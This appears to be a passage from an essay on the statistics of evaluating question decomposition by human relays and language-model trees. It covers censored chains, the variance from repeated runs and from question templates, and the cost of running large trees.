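Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, handles unfinished chains better than counting them as failures does, because it treats their running times as lower bounds on the time needed to find the answer. Suppose ten chains start, five stop unsolved after 30 minutes, and one of the other five finds the answer after an hour. Counting every stopped chain as a failure gives a success rate of 10% within the hour. Survival analysis estimates 20%, because only five chains were still running when the one succeeded.

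This method works only if chains stop for reasons unrelated to their prospects. If players abandoned the hopeless problems first, the 20% estimate would be too high. No method can give a precise estimate from four successes, because each one would shift the estimated curve a lot.

Like the film-review judgments, the 288 turns are not independent. The 103 volunteers took nearly three turns each on average, so one strong programmer could have contributed to several solutions. One player reportedly solved whole problems in a single turn. If that second-hand account is true, the four successes may depend on one or two people. A second relay with different volunteers might have solved none of the problems, or ten. Reporting which players took part in each successful chain would help readers judge how much the result depends on a few individuals.

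Recent guidance on human baselines calls for more of this kind of detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and the test conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and using a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

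A representative sample suits comparisons of AI with people in general, but it is less important for testing decomposition. Most adults can't write the programs that Project Euler requires, so a relay drawn from a representative sample would mainly have measured programming ability. Volunteers are acceptable if the experimenter randomly assigns them to relays or solo work. A later experiment could test other people.

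### What changes when the workers are models

Language models make repetition cheap. An experimenter can run the same tree ten times on every question without worrying that the workers will remember it, and can average out much of the luck in individual runs. Miller separates this luck from the variation between questions. If *V* is the variance in difficulty between questions, *W* the average variance between repeated runs on the same question, and *K* the number of runs per question, the variance of the average score over *n* questions is

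(V + W/K) / n.

More runs per question reduce only the second term. If the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. With 49 questions, the margin of error is then 14 points with one run per question and nine points with ten. Unlimited runs would still leave a margin of eight points, which only more questions can reduce.

Making the model less random is a poor substitute for repeated runs. At the lowest randomness setting, a model might always get a yes-or-no question right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always get one wrong if it previously answered it correctly 40% of the time. In Miller's example with two-option questions of evenly varying difficulty, this triples the variation between questions. Repeated runs then give identical answers, but the average score is no more reliable as a measure of performance on new questions.

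More runs also don't help when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, whether it works alone or in a team. In Tran and Kiela's error analysis, the single model and the team were both wrong on 61% of the questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on 69% with Qwen3-30B. The right answer appeared in either system's reasoning on only about 3% of those questions. More runs would probably have produced more wrong answers, and questions that both systems always get wrong can't help rank them.

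Question wording is another source of variation. When Tran and Kiela had a model rephrase every question without changing its meaning, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. That gain is more than half of the lone model's lead over the sequential team on the original wording. An experimenter should therefore test both methods on several wordings, but count all versions of a question as one unit.

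A few templates, such as the school trip with different towns and prices, can easily produce thousands of test questions. But a tree that handles one version of a question well will probably handle most of the others, so the results mainly measure performance on a few kinds of question. In Qiu's tests, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 maths problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

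Resampling the templates within the same test corrected part of the error, but the resulting intervals still missed the true score 15% of the time. Earlier results from other templates gave a better correction because they showed how much templates differ. Before running an expensive tree, an experimenter can therefore use a cheap single model to estimate how closely related the questions are, although the tree's results may vary differently.

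Experimenters who use models must still trade tree size against the number of questions, though at different prices. Running the $350 tree of 10,101 model calls once on each of 150 questions would cost about $52,500, while a seven-node tree would cost about $37 for the same questions. They can afford enough questions to compare small trees very precisely, but testing the largest trees on more than a few dozen questions is still expensive.
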